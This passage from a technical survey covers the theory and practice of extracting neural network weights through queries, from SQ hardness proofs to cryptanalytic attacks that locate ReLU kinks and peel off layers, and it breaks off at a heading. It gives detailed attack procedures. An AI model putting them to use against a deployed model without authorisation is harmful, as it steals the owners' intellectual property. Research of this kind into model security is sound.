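Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, proved this for units that output only the sign of their weighted sum, 1 or −1. Their proof follows two inputs through the network. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, so that c = 1 for identical directions and c = 0 for perpendicular ones. A random unit gives the two inputs different signs with probability equal to their angle divided by π. After one layer, the expected cosine is therefore

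$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(c).$$

In a very wide network, the cosine between two inputs falls from c = 0.9 to 0.71 after one layer, then to 0.51, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.14. Each later layer multiplies it by about 0.64, so after 20 layers it is below 0.0002 and inputs that started out similar look unrelated.

The network's labels therefore have almost no correlation with any function the learner could choose in advance, and an SQ algorithm can only measure such correlations. Das and colleagues show that an SQ algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in the depth to beat random guessing by a constant margin. When depth grows faster than log n, this number exceeds any polynomial in n.

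They could only conjecture the same for ReLU units. Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020) then proved it for a wide range of activations, including ReLU, in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*. They also showed that a constant fraction of the draws of the weights are hard, though not necessarily most, while the earlier proof showed only that some are.

Both results for ReLU depend on normalisation. Agarwal and colleagues shift and scale the activation so that its output on Gaussian values has mean 0 and variance 1, and rescale each layer's output to a fixed length. Without the shift, a ReLU's outputs are never negative, and random layers make inputs more similar instead of less. Two perpendicular inputs have cosine 0.32 after one wide ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

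Random ReLU networks without this normalisation can be quite simple functions. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) considers such networks as classifiers of bit strings. In simulations with two hidden layers, the label changed only after about a third of the bits, on average, had been flipped at random. With a truly random function, the label would change after two flips on average.

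Das and colleagues also tested learnability directly. They built random "teacher" networks with 512 inputs, 50 units per layer and depths from 2 to 20, normalising the layers where needed. For each teacher they generated 10 million labelled examples from uniformly random inputs. They then trained a "student" network on these examples, with access to the teacher's architecture and activation but not its weights.

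The researchers scored students by AUC, the chance that a student ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The score was close to 1 for shallow teachers and fell to 0.5, the same as random guessing, for deep ones. For sigmoid teachers the drop was sudden, from 0.95 at depth 11 to 0.5 at greater depths. Doubling the students' width made no significant difference.

Lack of data probably doesn't explain the failure, since a depth-20 teacher has roughly 70,000 weights and the student saw more than a hundred examples per weight. The experiment is good evidence that gradient training on random examples fails here, but it doesn't test an attacker who picks the inputs or sees more than the labels.

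The restriction to labels also matters for the theorems. Chen and colleagues describe a result by Vempala and Wilmes that there is an efficient, if artificial, SQ algorithm for any family of real-valued functions in which any two members almost never give the same output. General SQ bounds of this kind may therefore have little bearing on an interface that returns raw scores.

Das and colleagues also ask whether deep random networks might be cryptographic hash functions. As partial evidence, they show that once the depth is of order log n, where n is the number of input coordinates, a network's labels on any k inputs are close to independent coin flips, provided no two of the inputs are equal or opposite. But their bound on the deviation from independent coin flips is about k²/√n, so when n is 10,000 it guarantees nothing once k reaches 10. This falls short of what a pseudorandom function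 (PRF) requires, which is to look random after any polynomial number of queries.

### Small changes to a designed network

A designed network with some noise added falls between a designed network and a fully random one. This case matters because PRF networks occupy no volume in the space of weights, so their hardness might depend on the weights being set exactly right.

Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, show that hardness can survive noise. An adversary picks the weights and biases, and then every one of them receives independent Gaussian noise. The learner must succeed on the noisy network with high probability, and may take longer when the noise is smaller. Computer scientists call this smoothed analysis. Assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm learns depth-3 ReLU networks in this setting from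 random examples, even with Gaussian inputs. (These networks also have a ReLU at the output.)

The hard network tolerates the noise because its internal signals leave a margin for error, as digital circuits do. Certain hidden units act as detectors that can each switch off the output. Without noise, every detector receives at most −1 when none should fire, and at least one receives 2 or more when one should. The noise shifts each signal by at most 1/2, so a −1 becomes at most −1/2, which the ReLU still turns into exactly zero, and a 2 stays at least 3/2, which is enough to switch off the output.

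These hard networks therefore occupy some volume, but very little. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The chance that every weight lands within 0.01 of the corresponding weight in a given hard network is at most 0.01^1000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. So robustness to small noise gives no reason to expect random weights to produce a hard network.

At depth 2, noise in the weights removes the hardness if the inputs are Gaussian. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this case, and one version allows nearly 5,000 hidden units with 100-dimensional inputs. The noise helps because it makes the weight vectors point in sufficiently different directions. But at depth 3, Daniely and colleagues prove hardness even when every weight matrix has this property.

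They also show that depth-2 networks with noisy weights become hard to learn again under a different input distribution. Each input starts as a string of mostly ones, where each position is zero with probability 1/√d, and then receives its own Gaussian noise. This distribution doesn't depend on the weights, so a shallow network can be hard to learn even when no adversary chooses the inputs after seeing the weights.

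### Which results cover queries

None of the hardness theorems above for random or perturbed weights covers an attacker who chooses the inputs. For the shallow networks from 2020, the hardness disappears when the attacker can choose them.

Those networks have no biases, so shrinking the input shrinks the sum inside the clip by the same factor. An attacker can send inputs so small that the sum never reaches 1, then scale the answers back up. This removes the clip and leaves a plain depth-2 network. With Gaussian weights and fewer units than inputs, the weight vectors are linearly independent with probability 1. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) cites an earlier polynomial-time query algorithm by Milli and colleagues for that case. Once the attacker has recovered the network, a hostile input distribution no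 longer helps the owner.

Daniely and Granot's method works on depth-2 networks under mild conditions. It also works on a rich class of depth-3 networks, including most of those whose first hidden layer is narrower than the input, subject to a condition on the second layer. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) removes the conditions on the weights of depth-2 networks and measures error on Gaussian inputs. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) tested attacks of this kind and found that networks with random weights were much faster to extract than networks trained on images of handwritten digits.

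The proof for noisy depth-3 networks doesn't extend to queries as it stands. Its margins hold for inputs of length up to 2n, about twice the length of a typical Gaussian input. An attacker could send much longer inputs, and the noise in the weights might then become visible in the output.

A theorem that protects a typical network against a typical attacker would need to cover natural weights, natural inputs and free queries together. No such theorem seems to have appeared through 2024, though this is less certain for 2025 and 2026. The closest result, by Chen and colleagues, has Gaussian inputs and free queries, but its weights encode a PRF. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses more realistic inputs, which lie on a manifold (a smooth surface of lower dimension), but it also relies on designed weights and allows only random examples.

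In the table below, "hard" means hard under the assumptions of each theorem, and the two SQ results need no unproved assumption.

| Result | Depth | Weights | Inputs | Access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Constant | Designed around a PRF | Gaussian | Queries | Hard |
| Daniely and Vardi, 2020 | 2, with clipped output | Gaussian, uniform or sign | Chosen after the weights | Examples | Hard for most draws |
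| Daniely and colleagues, *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* | Any constant | Gaussian | Any distribution on a sphere, fixed before the weights | Examples | Learnable to constant error |
| Das and colleagues | More than log n | Gaussian, sign units | Uniform bit strings, no two opposite | SQ | Hard for some draws |
| Agarwal and colleagues | More than log n | Gaussian, normalised units | Uniform bit strings, no two opposite | SQ | Hard for a constant fraction of draws |
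| Daniely and colleagues, *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* | 3 | Designed, plus small noise | Gaussian | Examples | Hard |
| The same paper | 2 | Designed, plus small noise | Mostly-ones bit strings, plus noise | Examples | Hard |
| *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* | 2 | Arbitrary, plus small noise | Gaussian | Examples | Learnable |
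| *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* | 2 | Arbitrary | Gaussian | Queries | Learnable |
| Daniely and Granot | 2, and many networks of depth 3 | In general position | Any, since recovery is exact | Queries | Learnable |

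## How trained networks differ from designed and from random ones

A deployed model gets its weights from training, not from a designer or from independent random draws. Anyone who argues that such a model is easy to copy because its weights are natural, or because its function is smooth, has to define that property, show that ordinary training produces it, and show that an efficient attack works on every network that has it. Researchers have found several properties that ordinary training seems to produce, but finding one that guarantees an efficient attack is much harder.

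### Counting linear pieces

A linear region of a ReLU network is a part of the input space where the network computes a single linear function. The two-unit ramp has three linear regions. Deep networks can have far more, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) showed how the number can grow exponentially with depth. For example, one layer can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and pass the result to another layer that folds it again. Each fold doubles the number of teeth in the network's sawtooth graph, and a construction by Matus Telgarsky reaches about a million teeth with 64 units.

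Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that a little random noise in the weights and biases removed much of this sawtooth's structure. They also trained ordinary networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, to a test accuracy of 95 to 98%. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions started out almost equal to the number of units, dipped slightly early in training, then recovered, and never moved far from its starting value.

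A network with three hidden layers of 64 units can have up to 65³ = 274,625 pieces along a line, because each unit can cut each piece from the earlier layers at most once. The rule Hanin and Rolnick observed gives about 192 pieces. In a plane through three training images, they found on the order of 192² (about 37,000) regions for a network of this size.

The count stays low because a unit adds a kink only where its weighted sum crosses zero. To add many kinks, the sum has to cross zero many times, which takes either very steep slopes or slopes and biases that fit together precisely. Random weights rarely produce either, and gradient descent doesn't seem to find them easily. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick found that even networks that had to memorise random labels ended up with roughly as many regions as they started with. They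 also proved an upper bound on the average count, but its constants depend on the slopes and biases, and they concede that nothing guarantees those constants stay bounded during training.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which the number of linear regions near the training examples fell significantly in the last phase of training, while the network became more robust to small malicious changes in its inputs.

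An attacker who looks for kinks along a line in such a network therefore has to find hundreds of them, not exponentially many. Some are very close together, though. In the MNIST networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N for N units, but individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude. Finding the smallest regions would take very precise queries.

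A network with few linear pieces along any line can still be hard to extract. The ten-feature box network described earlier has at most 13, yet extracting it exactly can take 10²⁴ queries. The networks of Chen and colleagues that compute pseudorandom functions (PRFs) also have a low count. With six hidden layers of width w, such a network has at most (w + 1)⁶ pieces along a line, which is polynomial in w. Some of the hard networks in the previous section also survive small noise in every weight, unlike the sawtooth.

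Having many regions doesn't prevent extraction either. A single hidden layer of 192 units typically divides a 784-dimensional input space into 2¹⁹² regions (about 6 × 10⁵⁷), because the units can switch on and off in every combination. Yet an efficient algorithm can learn any network with one hidden layer from queries.

Region counts don't apply directly to large language models because these models contain operations that are not piecewise linear. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) gives bounds for an idealised version of the transformer, the architecture behind these models, but its lower bound again relies on specially chosen weights.

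In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) studied real models with up to 70 billion parameters and constructed, for a given input, a linear map that reproduces the model's prediction almost exactly. This constrains the models less than it may seem to, because the map changes from input to input, and some linear map takes any non-zero input to any desired output. Computing Golden's map also requires access to the model's internals. The maps operate in very low-dimensional subspaces, which is a more informative finding. Language models also have low logit rank, another kind of low-dimensional structure, which *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) measures.

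### Slowly varying functions

We can define "smooth" more exactly in terms of frequency. A function can be written as a sum of sine waves, and if the function is smooth, most of the weight is on the waves that oscillate slowly.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. When they nudged the trained weights in random directions, the fast waves deteriorated first, which suggests that rapid variation requires finely tuned weights. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives the same order of learning from gradient descent in simplified networks and confirms it experimentally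 in realistic deep networks.

This bias makes ordinary training unlikely to produce some of the designed networks by accident. With 100 inputs, for example, the triangle wave of Li and colleagues oscillates at least 20 times per unit of length.

But slow variation alone does not make an attack efficient when there are many inputs. A wave over 100 inputs has a separate frequency for each input. Even if each frequency can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, different waves, and no attacker could estimate that many coefficients one by one.

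The bias also differs between inputs near the data and the rest of the input space. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured it in image classifiers for the standard collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce higher frequencies overall but lower ones near the examples. Better classifiers may therefore be easier to imitate on realistic images but harder to reproduce across the whole input space, although the study didn't test extraction.

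### Functions with short descriptions

A function can also be called simple if it has a short description. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate K for every function, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, estimated it with a measure from data compression.

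Their main experiments used networks with 7 input bits. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which functions came up. For weights of moderate size, the probability of a function scaled roughly as

$$P(f) \sim 2^{-K(f)}.$$

The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, which cancels the fall in each function's probability. There are about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions with complexity 100 as with complexity 20, but a random network is about 2⁸⁰ times less likely to compute any particular one of them. It is therefore roughly as likely to compute a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 100, whereas a function picked uniformly at random is almost certain to be complex.

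The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they classified all 64 correctly. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The networks did much better than that when the target function was simple. Much larger starting weights weakened the bias towards simple functions and made generalisation worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. All the networks did poorly on very complex targets.

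Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For these datasets, they had to use a different complexity measure, which estimates how densely the boundaries between predicted classes are packed. They caution that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces.

A short description limits how many examples an attacker needs, but not how much computation. A PRF with a 128-bit key is fully described by its program and the key, so an attacker who knows the program has only 2¹²⁸ candidates to consider. By a standard counting bound, about 9,200 random examples are enough to eliminate, with 95% confidence, every candidate that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs. But the attacker still has to find a key that fits the examples, and the security of the PRF means there is no efficient way to do so.

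An efficient compressor would not find the PRF's short description, because the PRF's outputs look random. The measured bias is therefore some evidence that ordinary training rarely ends at a PRF, but not that every function training does reach is easy to learn.

### Inputs near a low-dimensional surface

The manifold hypothesis is that real inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. If it is true, a complicated function might still be easy to copy on customers' data.

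*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* includes estimates of the dimension of the surface on which small 784-pixel images lie. The estimates come from a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to remove noise from images. Near a given image, the model's corrections point back towards the surface, so the number of independent directions among them shows how many dimensions lead off it. Subtracting that number from 784 gives the surface's dimension. The estimates ranged from 66 to 120 for the ten handwritten digits and from 125 to 596 for ten types of clothing.

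The same paper proves that low dimension alone doesn't make learning easy. The proof uses a curve, which has just one dimension, that winds through a high-dimensional cube in the order of a Gray code. This is a list of bit strings in which each string differs from the one before in a single position, such as

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

With 100 bits, a curve of this kind passes close to about 10³⁰ corners of the cube, and a random point on it looks almost like a random bit string. Learning a parity from such points is therefore exponentially hard for a statistical query (SQ) algorithm, even though a network with one hidden layer can compute the parity. Another version of the proof uses cryptographic assumptions to show hardness for every efficient algorithm that learns from random examples.

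The curve doesn't need sharp turns. Its reach, the distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the curve, can grow as n^c for any positive c < 1/2, where n is the number of inputs. But the parity gives no protection against an attacker who can submit inputs off the curve.

Learning becomes easy under extra conditions. The dimension d of the surface must stay fixed as n grows, and polynomially many random samples must be enough for almost all of the surface to be close to a sample. The network must have constant depth, with width and weights at most polynomial in n. These limits on the network keep its output from changing too quickly, so the learner can answer a new input with the output at the nearest sample.

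The sampling condition holds, for example, if the surface's curvature has a positive lower bound, as a sphere's does. It also holds if the reach grows faster than √n, because the surface's volume then stays polynomial. In experiments on a 10-dimensional sphere, 1,000 training examples gave low test error regardless of how many coordinates the input had. On the winding curve, training succeeded only when the input had few coordinates.

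These conditions don't explain why image classifiers are easy to imitate. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of samples the proof needs grows like (1/ε)^d, where ε is the distance between neighbouring samples. If d is 66, halving that distance takes 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, times as many samples, yet networks learn to read MNIST digits from 60,000 images. The large differences between classes complicate the analysis further. The paper places real data in an intermediate regime where learnability is an open question. Text consists of discrete symbols, so the analysis doesn't apply to it directly.

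A copy that matches the victim on the surface where the data lie may still behave very differently elsewhere. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks, identical except for their random starting weights, to label points along a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals. Both were almost perfectly accurate on the curve but differed widely away from it. More petals made fast-varying signals easier to learn, because a function that varies slowly across the input space can still vary quickly along an intricate curve. Low-dimensional data can therefore weaken the networks' bias towards slow variation.

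### Training from a contrived start

Even if ordinary networks are simple, training alone doesn't guarantee it. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if some polynomial-time algorithm learns a family of functions from random examples, then a polynomial-size neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time, can learn the family with almost the same accuracy.

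The network needs special starting weights, but anyone can compute these in polynomial time without knowing the target function. In effect, the starting network is a computer that uses some of its weights as memory, and the training updates carry out the steps of the imitated algorithm.

Parities show that this has little to do with smoothness. Flipping any bit in the secret set changes the label, so a parity on many bits varies very quickly. Stochastic gradient descent can still learn it from a suitable initialization. But gradient descent fails when each update averages over all possible examples and has even a tiny amount of noise, unless it runs for exponentially many steps.

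Training by gradient descent therefore doesn't guarantee that a function is simple. An owner could write a pseudorandom function and its secret key into the starting weights, then train the rest of the model around them. If training left those weights intact, the trained network would contain a function nobody can efficiently learn.

Ordinary training differs from the training used in the universality proof. Owners usually start from random weights, or from a model that began that way, and train on photographs or text that nobody arranged to drive a simulated computer. They also average each update over a batch of examples, whereas the proof uses one at a time. Measurements of regions, frequencies and complexity all suggest that training under ordinary conditions favours simplicity. These are reasonable grounds for expecting simple networks in practice, but they cover only the networks that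 researchers have measured, most of them small, and don't prove that ordinary training always produces simple ones.

Abbe and Sandon did propose a step towards such a theorem. For a target function h and a random network G, let

$$\mathrm{Pred}(h) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[\bigl(\mathbb{E}_X[h(X)\,G(X)]\bigr)^2\right].$$

One conjecture is that if the average squared correlation between a target function h and a random network shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in the number of inputs, gradient training from random weights cannot learn h in polynomially many steps. A proof would show that some functions are too hard for ordinary training to learn, but not that the functions it can learn are easy to extract.

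There is no accepted formal definition of a trained network. Hanin and Rolnick sketch a set of functions that a network has a non-negligible chance of learning by gradient descent, but they say this is not a formal definition. One could define trained weights as whatever a given training procedure produces from a given data distribution, but nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution of weights.

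Theorems that cover every network of a given architecture, such as the query algorithm for one hidden layer, apply to trained networks however "trained" is defined. For most deeper networks, average-case theorems don't show whether trained weights are hard or easy to extract. The hardness proofs use other weight distributions, and the 2023 algorithm for random networks assumes the weights are independent, which is no longer true after training.

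## Recovering the weights of trained ReLU networks

Researchers have extracted the weights of some trained networks, though no theorem settles whether trained weights are hard to extract. The most precise attacks find the kinks in the victim model's output and calculate the weights from the change in slope at each one, without training a copy.

### Reading weights off a graph

Take a network with one input and two units:

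$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x-1) - \max(0, x-3).$$

Its slope is 0 up to x = 1, then 2 up to x = 3, then 1. The slope changes by +2 at the first kink and by −1 at the second, and these changes are the two output weights. The positions of the kinks give the biases. (Rescaling a unit doesn't change the function, so the attacker can set both incoming weights to 1.)

The attacker can see only the answers to queries, not the graph, but the search method of Jagielski and colleagues needs very few queries. Suppose the attacker searches between 0 and 5, and two neighbouring queries at each end give the line y = 0 on the left and y = x + 1 on the right. If there were only one kink, it would lie where these lines cross, at x = −1. That is outside the range, so there must be more than one.

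The attacker then splits the range at x = 2, where f(2) = 2 and the slope is 2. On the left half, the lines y = 0 and y = 2x − 2 cross at x = 1, where the network returns the predicted value, 0. On the right half, y = 2x − 2 and y = x + 1 cross at x = 3, where the network returns the predicted value, 4. The attacker has now located both kinks with eight queries. Binary search gains one bit of precision per query, whereas this method gets more than 20 bits from a fixed number of queries.

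The change in slope at a kink doesn't show which side the unit is active on. The unit 2·max(0, 1 − x) also changes the slope by +2 at x = 1, but it is active on the left. In this example, the four possible combinations of directions would give a slope of 0, −2, 1 or −1 at the far left, and only 0 matches the network's slope there. With n units there are 2ⁿ combinations, so larger networks need a method that avoids trying them all.

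### One hidden layer and many inputs

Jagielski and colleagues carried out this attack on networks with hundreds of inputs. They queried each network along a random line through its input space. Each unit's weighted sum rises or falls steadily along the line, so the unit switches on or off exactly once, and the output of a network with h hidden units has h kinks.

Suppose x is a kink of a unit with incoming weights w and output weight a. The attacker takes a small step ε in a direction Δ, and the same step backwards:

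$$f(x+\varepsilon\Delta) + f(x-\varepsilon\Delta) - 2f(x) = \varepsilon\, a\, |w\cdot\Delta|.$$

Every other unit is linear near x, so its contributions cancel and only the switching unit's contribution remains. For example, let w = (3, −2) and a = 5. A step along the first input gives 15ε and a step along the second gives 10ε, so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2 in magnitude. A step along both at once gives 5ε. It would give 25ε if the weights had the same sign, so their signs are opposite. The attacker therefore knows that w is (3, −2) or (−3, 2), up to scale.

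To find each unit's active side, the attacker starts from an input where every unit's weighted sum is zero, then changes only one unit's sum, once by +1 and once by −1. The output changes only when the move is toward that unit's active side. This takes about two queries per unit instead of a search through 2^h combinations. Once the hidden layer is known, the output is a linear function of known quantities, so least squares gives the last layer without new queries.

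The attack assumes that the interface returns logits as 64-bit numbers. It also requires more inputs than hidden units, and the hidden units' weight vectors must be linearly independent. Otherwise, the attacker might not be able to change one unit's weighted sum while holding the others at zero. The experiments used at least 100 more inputs than hidden units, which made linear dependence very unlikely.

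The target networks were trained on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. For an MNIST network with 12,500 parameters, the attack used about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images. For one with 100,000 parameters, the attack used about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the target on two images.

Even so, the larger copies were not functionally equivalent to the networks they copied. About one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and a single wrong weight also makes the unit's bias wrong, which affects every input. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) measured a worst-case output error of about 34 for the older attack on a network with 100,480 parameters. Their improved attack reduced the worst-case error to below one ten-millionth.

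### Why the hardness proofs don't stop this attack

Das and colleagues proved that deep random networks are hard for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which receive only noisy averages. The kink attack isn't an SQ algorithm, because it depends on individual answers. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the differences in the example above are 0.000015 and 0.00001, and a tolerance of 0.001 would hide them. Averaging over typical inputs wouldn't help either, because almost none of them lie exactly on a kink. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the SQ results don't establish cryptographic hardness for other kinds of algorithm.

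The attack escapes the SQ bound but still fails on the box networks described earlier. These networks output zero almost everywhere, and a random line usually misses the box, so it crosses no kinks. The ReLU at the output hides the kinks. Without it, the network would be a sum of tents, and each tent's kinks would run across the whole input space.

Chen and colleagues construct networks that compute a pseudorandom function (PRF). These networks have visible kinks, but finding them doesn't help, because the design ensures that real-valued queries reveal no more about the key than queries on bit strings do.

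The provably efficient query algorithms for shallow networks work on trained networks as well as random ones, as long as the weights meet any conditions the theorems set. Milli and colleagues' 2019 method for one hidden layer assumed the attacker could also see gradients, and Jagielski and colleagues replaced the gradients with differences between the network's ordinary outputs. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, note that for one hidden layer, Daniely and Granot's method works without the attacker knowing the number of units.

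### Peeling off one layer at a time

Deeper networks are harder to recover because a kink may come from any layer and the attacker controls the inputs of later units only indirectly. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by recovering the first layer, calculating its outputs for any query, and then treating the second layer as the first.

The largest network they extracted was the MNIST network, with 100,480 parameters and one hidden layer. Extracting it took about three million queries and less than an hour. The deepest had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. Finding the signs could take time exponential in the number of units, which limited the attack to small networks.

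Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) replaced the exponential search with polynomial-time methods and tested them on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, or 1.2 million parameters. According to Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, the experiment assumed that the attacker already knew the weights apart from each unit's overall sign, although people sometimes cite this network as the largest extracted. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* showed that finding those weights was the bottleneck. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, the attack had recovered only six of the fourth layer's units after 36 hours, even though it was given the earlier layers.

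Two papers that first appeared in 2024 removed the need for logits. Chen, Dong and colleagues began the work on interfaces that return only a label, and Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues followed with an attack they described as polynomial-time. An attacker who sees only labels can find the boundary between two classes by bisection and follow it. The boundary usually bends where a hidden unit switches on or off.

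Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Extraction meets Distillation* that two suitable bends are enough to find the direction of a first-layer unit's weights, if the network has at least three inputs and the bends give different constraints. The attacker still has to find the bends, which Ito and colleagues argue can become exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

### Reaching eight hidden layers

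Liu and colleagues, who see the logits, found two reasons why the layer-by-layer attack had stalled.

The equations for a deep unit's weights often have more than one solution. Suppose six signals enter the unit at a kink, but only three units in an earlier layer are active. The six signals then depend on just three numbers, so the attacker can't vary them independently. In the fourth layer of one tested network, only about 6% of kinks gave equations with a unique solution. Liu and colleagues combine the solution sets from pairs of kinks that belong to the same unit, which makes at least 90% of the kinks usable.

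Kinks from deeper layers can also look as if they came from the layer under attack. If a deeper unit switches at two inputs and the units in between are in the same state at both, the two kinks give matching but false weights. To catch these false weights, Liu and colleagues follow each unit's switching surface. If the surface bends anywhere that the recovered layers don't predict, the unit must lie deeper.

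The complete attack was tested on three trained networks, each with eight hidden layers. On an MNIST network with eight units per layer and about 6,800 parameters, it took about 300 million queries and 1.8 hours. A CIFAR-10 network with the same layer width has more parameters, about 25,200, because its input images are larger, and the attack took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours. On the third network, which has 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered only 12 of the 16 units, all imprecisely.

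The attack recovered 99.9% of the weights that matter in the CIFAR-10 network, but this figure overstates its success because about 98% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In several deeper layers, the attack missed between 5 and 10% of the weights that matter. Liu and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of the input region where no missing weight affects the output. Coverage was 73% for the CIFAR-10 network and 75% for the smaller MNIST one. On about that share of inputs, the relative error was below 0.04% for the CIFAR-10 copy and 0.003% for the MNIST copy.

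Some of the missing weights cannot be recovered from kinks. If a unit switches only at inputs where an earlier unit feeding it is off, no kink carries information about the weight between them, although that weight still matters wherever both units are on. One such weight in the smaller MNIST network affected the output on 11% of inputs. Searching twice as many kinks in this network raised coverage only from 74.1% to 74.8% in tests where each layer was attacked with the earlier layers given.

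Units that never switch between on and off in the region of interest are easier to handle. An attacker can ignore those that are always off and absorb those that are always on into the last layer, but the copy may then be wrong outside that region.

Liu and colleagues describe their attack as polynomial-time, but this can't hold for every ReLU network. Some constant-depth networks compute pseudorandom functions, and an attack that copied every constant-depth network in polynomial time would break those functions. The attack's running time must therefore depend on favourable weights, such as weights that produce enough visible kinks.

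### Hidden architectures

The attacks so far require the number of layers and units in the victim network. Shen and colleagues showed that an attacker can work this out during the extraction. The attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and attempts part of the recovery each time. If the guess is one too high, every weight vector recovered in the next layer ends in a zero, because the extra unit doesn't exist. In one example, the quantity used to test for this fell by about seven orders of magnitude once the guess exceeded the true width.

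The attack worked on every network the researchers tested, including some whose hidden layers were wider than the input. The networks were trained on either random data or MNIST. The largest one reported in detail, an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 units, had a worst output error of about 10⁻⁸ after extraction. In three of the tests on smaller networks, the researchers supplied the correct signs, so those runs don't demonstrate a complete attack.

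The table compares complete extractions of trained networks from raw outputs.

| Attack | Training data | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | MNIST | 1 of 128 units | 100,000 | 3 million | Under an hour |
| Liu and colleagues | MNIST | 8 of 8 units | 6,800 | 300 million | 1.8 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 of 8 units | 25,200 | 930 million | 19.5 hours |
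| Shen and colleagues | MNIST | 2 of 64 units | 55,000 | 8 million | 44 minutes |

Deeper networks take more queries to extract. The eight-layer MNIST network has about a fifteenth as many parameters as the one-layer network in the first row, but extracting it took a hundred times as many queries.

### Convolutional networks and other activations

In a convolutional network, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the image, and many units share the same weights. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to recover the architecture. A recovered weight vector is non-zero only on the unit's patch, so a 5 × 5 patch means a 5 × 5 filter, and the distance between neighbouring patches shows how far the filter moves at each step. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, produces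 another kind of kink where two of those values tie.

Recovering all the parameters of a victim network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes. Working out the architecture took 17 seconds of that time and required no extra queries. The method also recovered the architecture of a network with three convolutional layers, trained on MNIST to a test accuracy of 89%. It works with labels alone as well as with logits, since both kinds of attack produce the same weight vectors.

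Carlini and colleagues identified piecewise-linear activation as the only assumption essential to their attack, and the first extensions kept it. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) extracted networks whose units apply a learned slope to negative inputs instead of outputting zero. Some of these networks were trained on MNIST.

Later attacks extend beyond ReLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) describes another group's attacks on five activations, including ELU, which is curved for negative inputs. At the CRYPTO 2026 conference, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented an attack on deep networks with non-linear activations. A model's owner therefore can't rely on a curved activation alone to keep the weights secret.

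### Combining extraction with distillation

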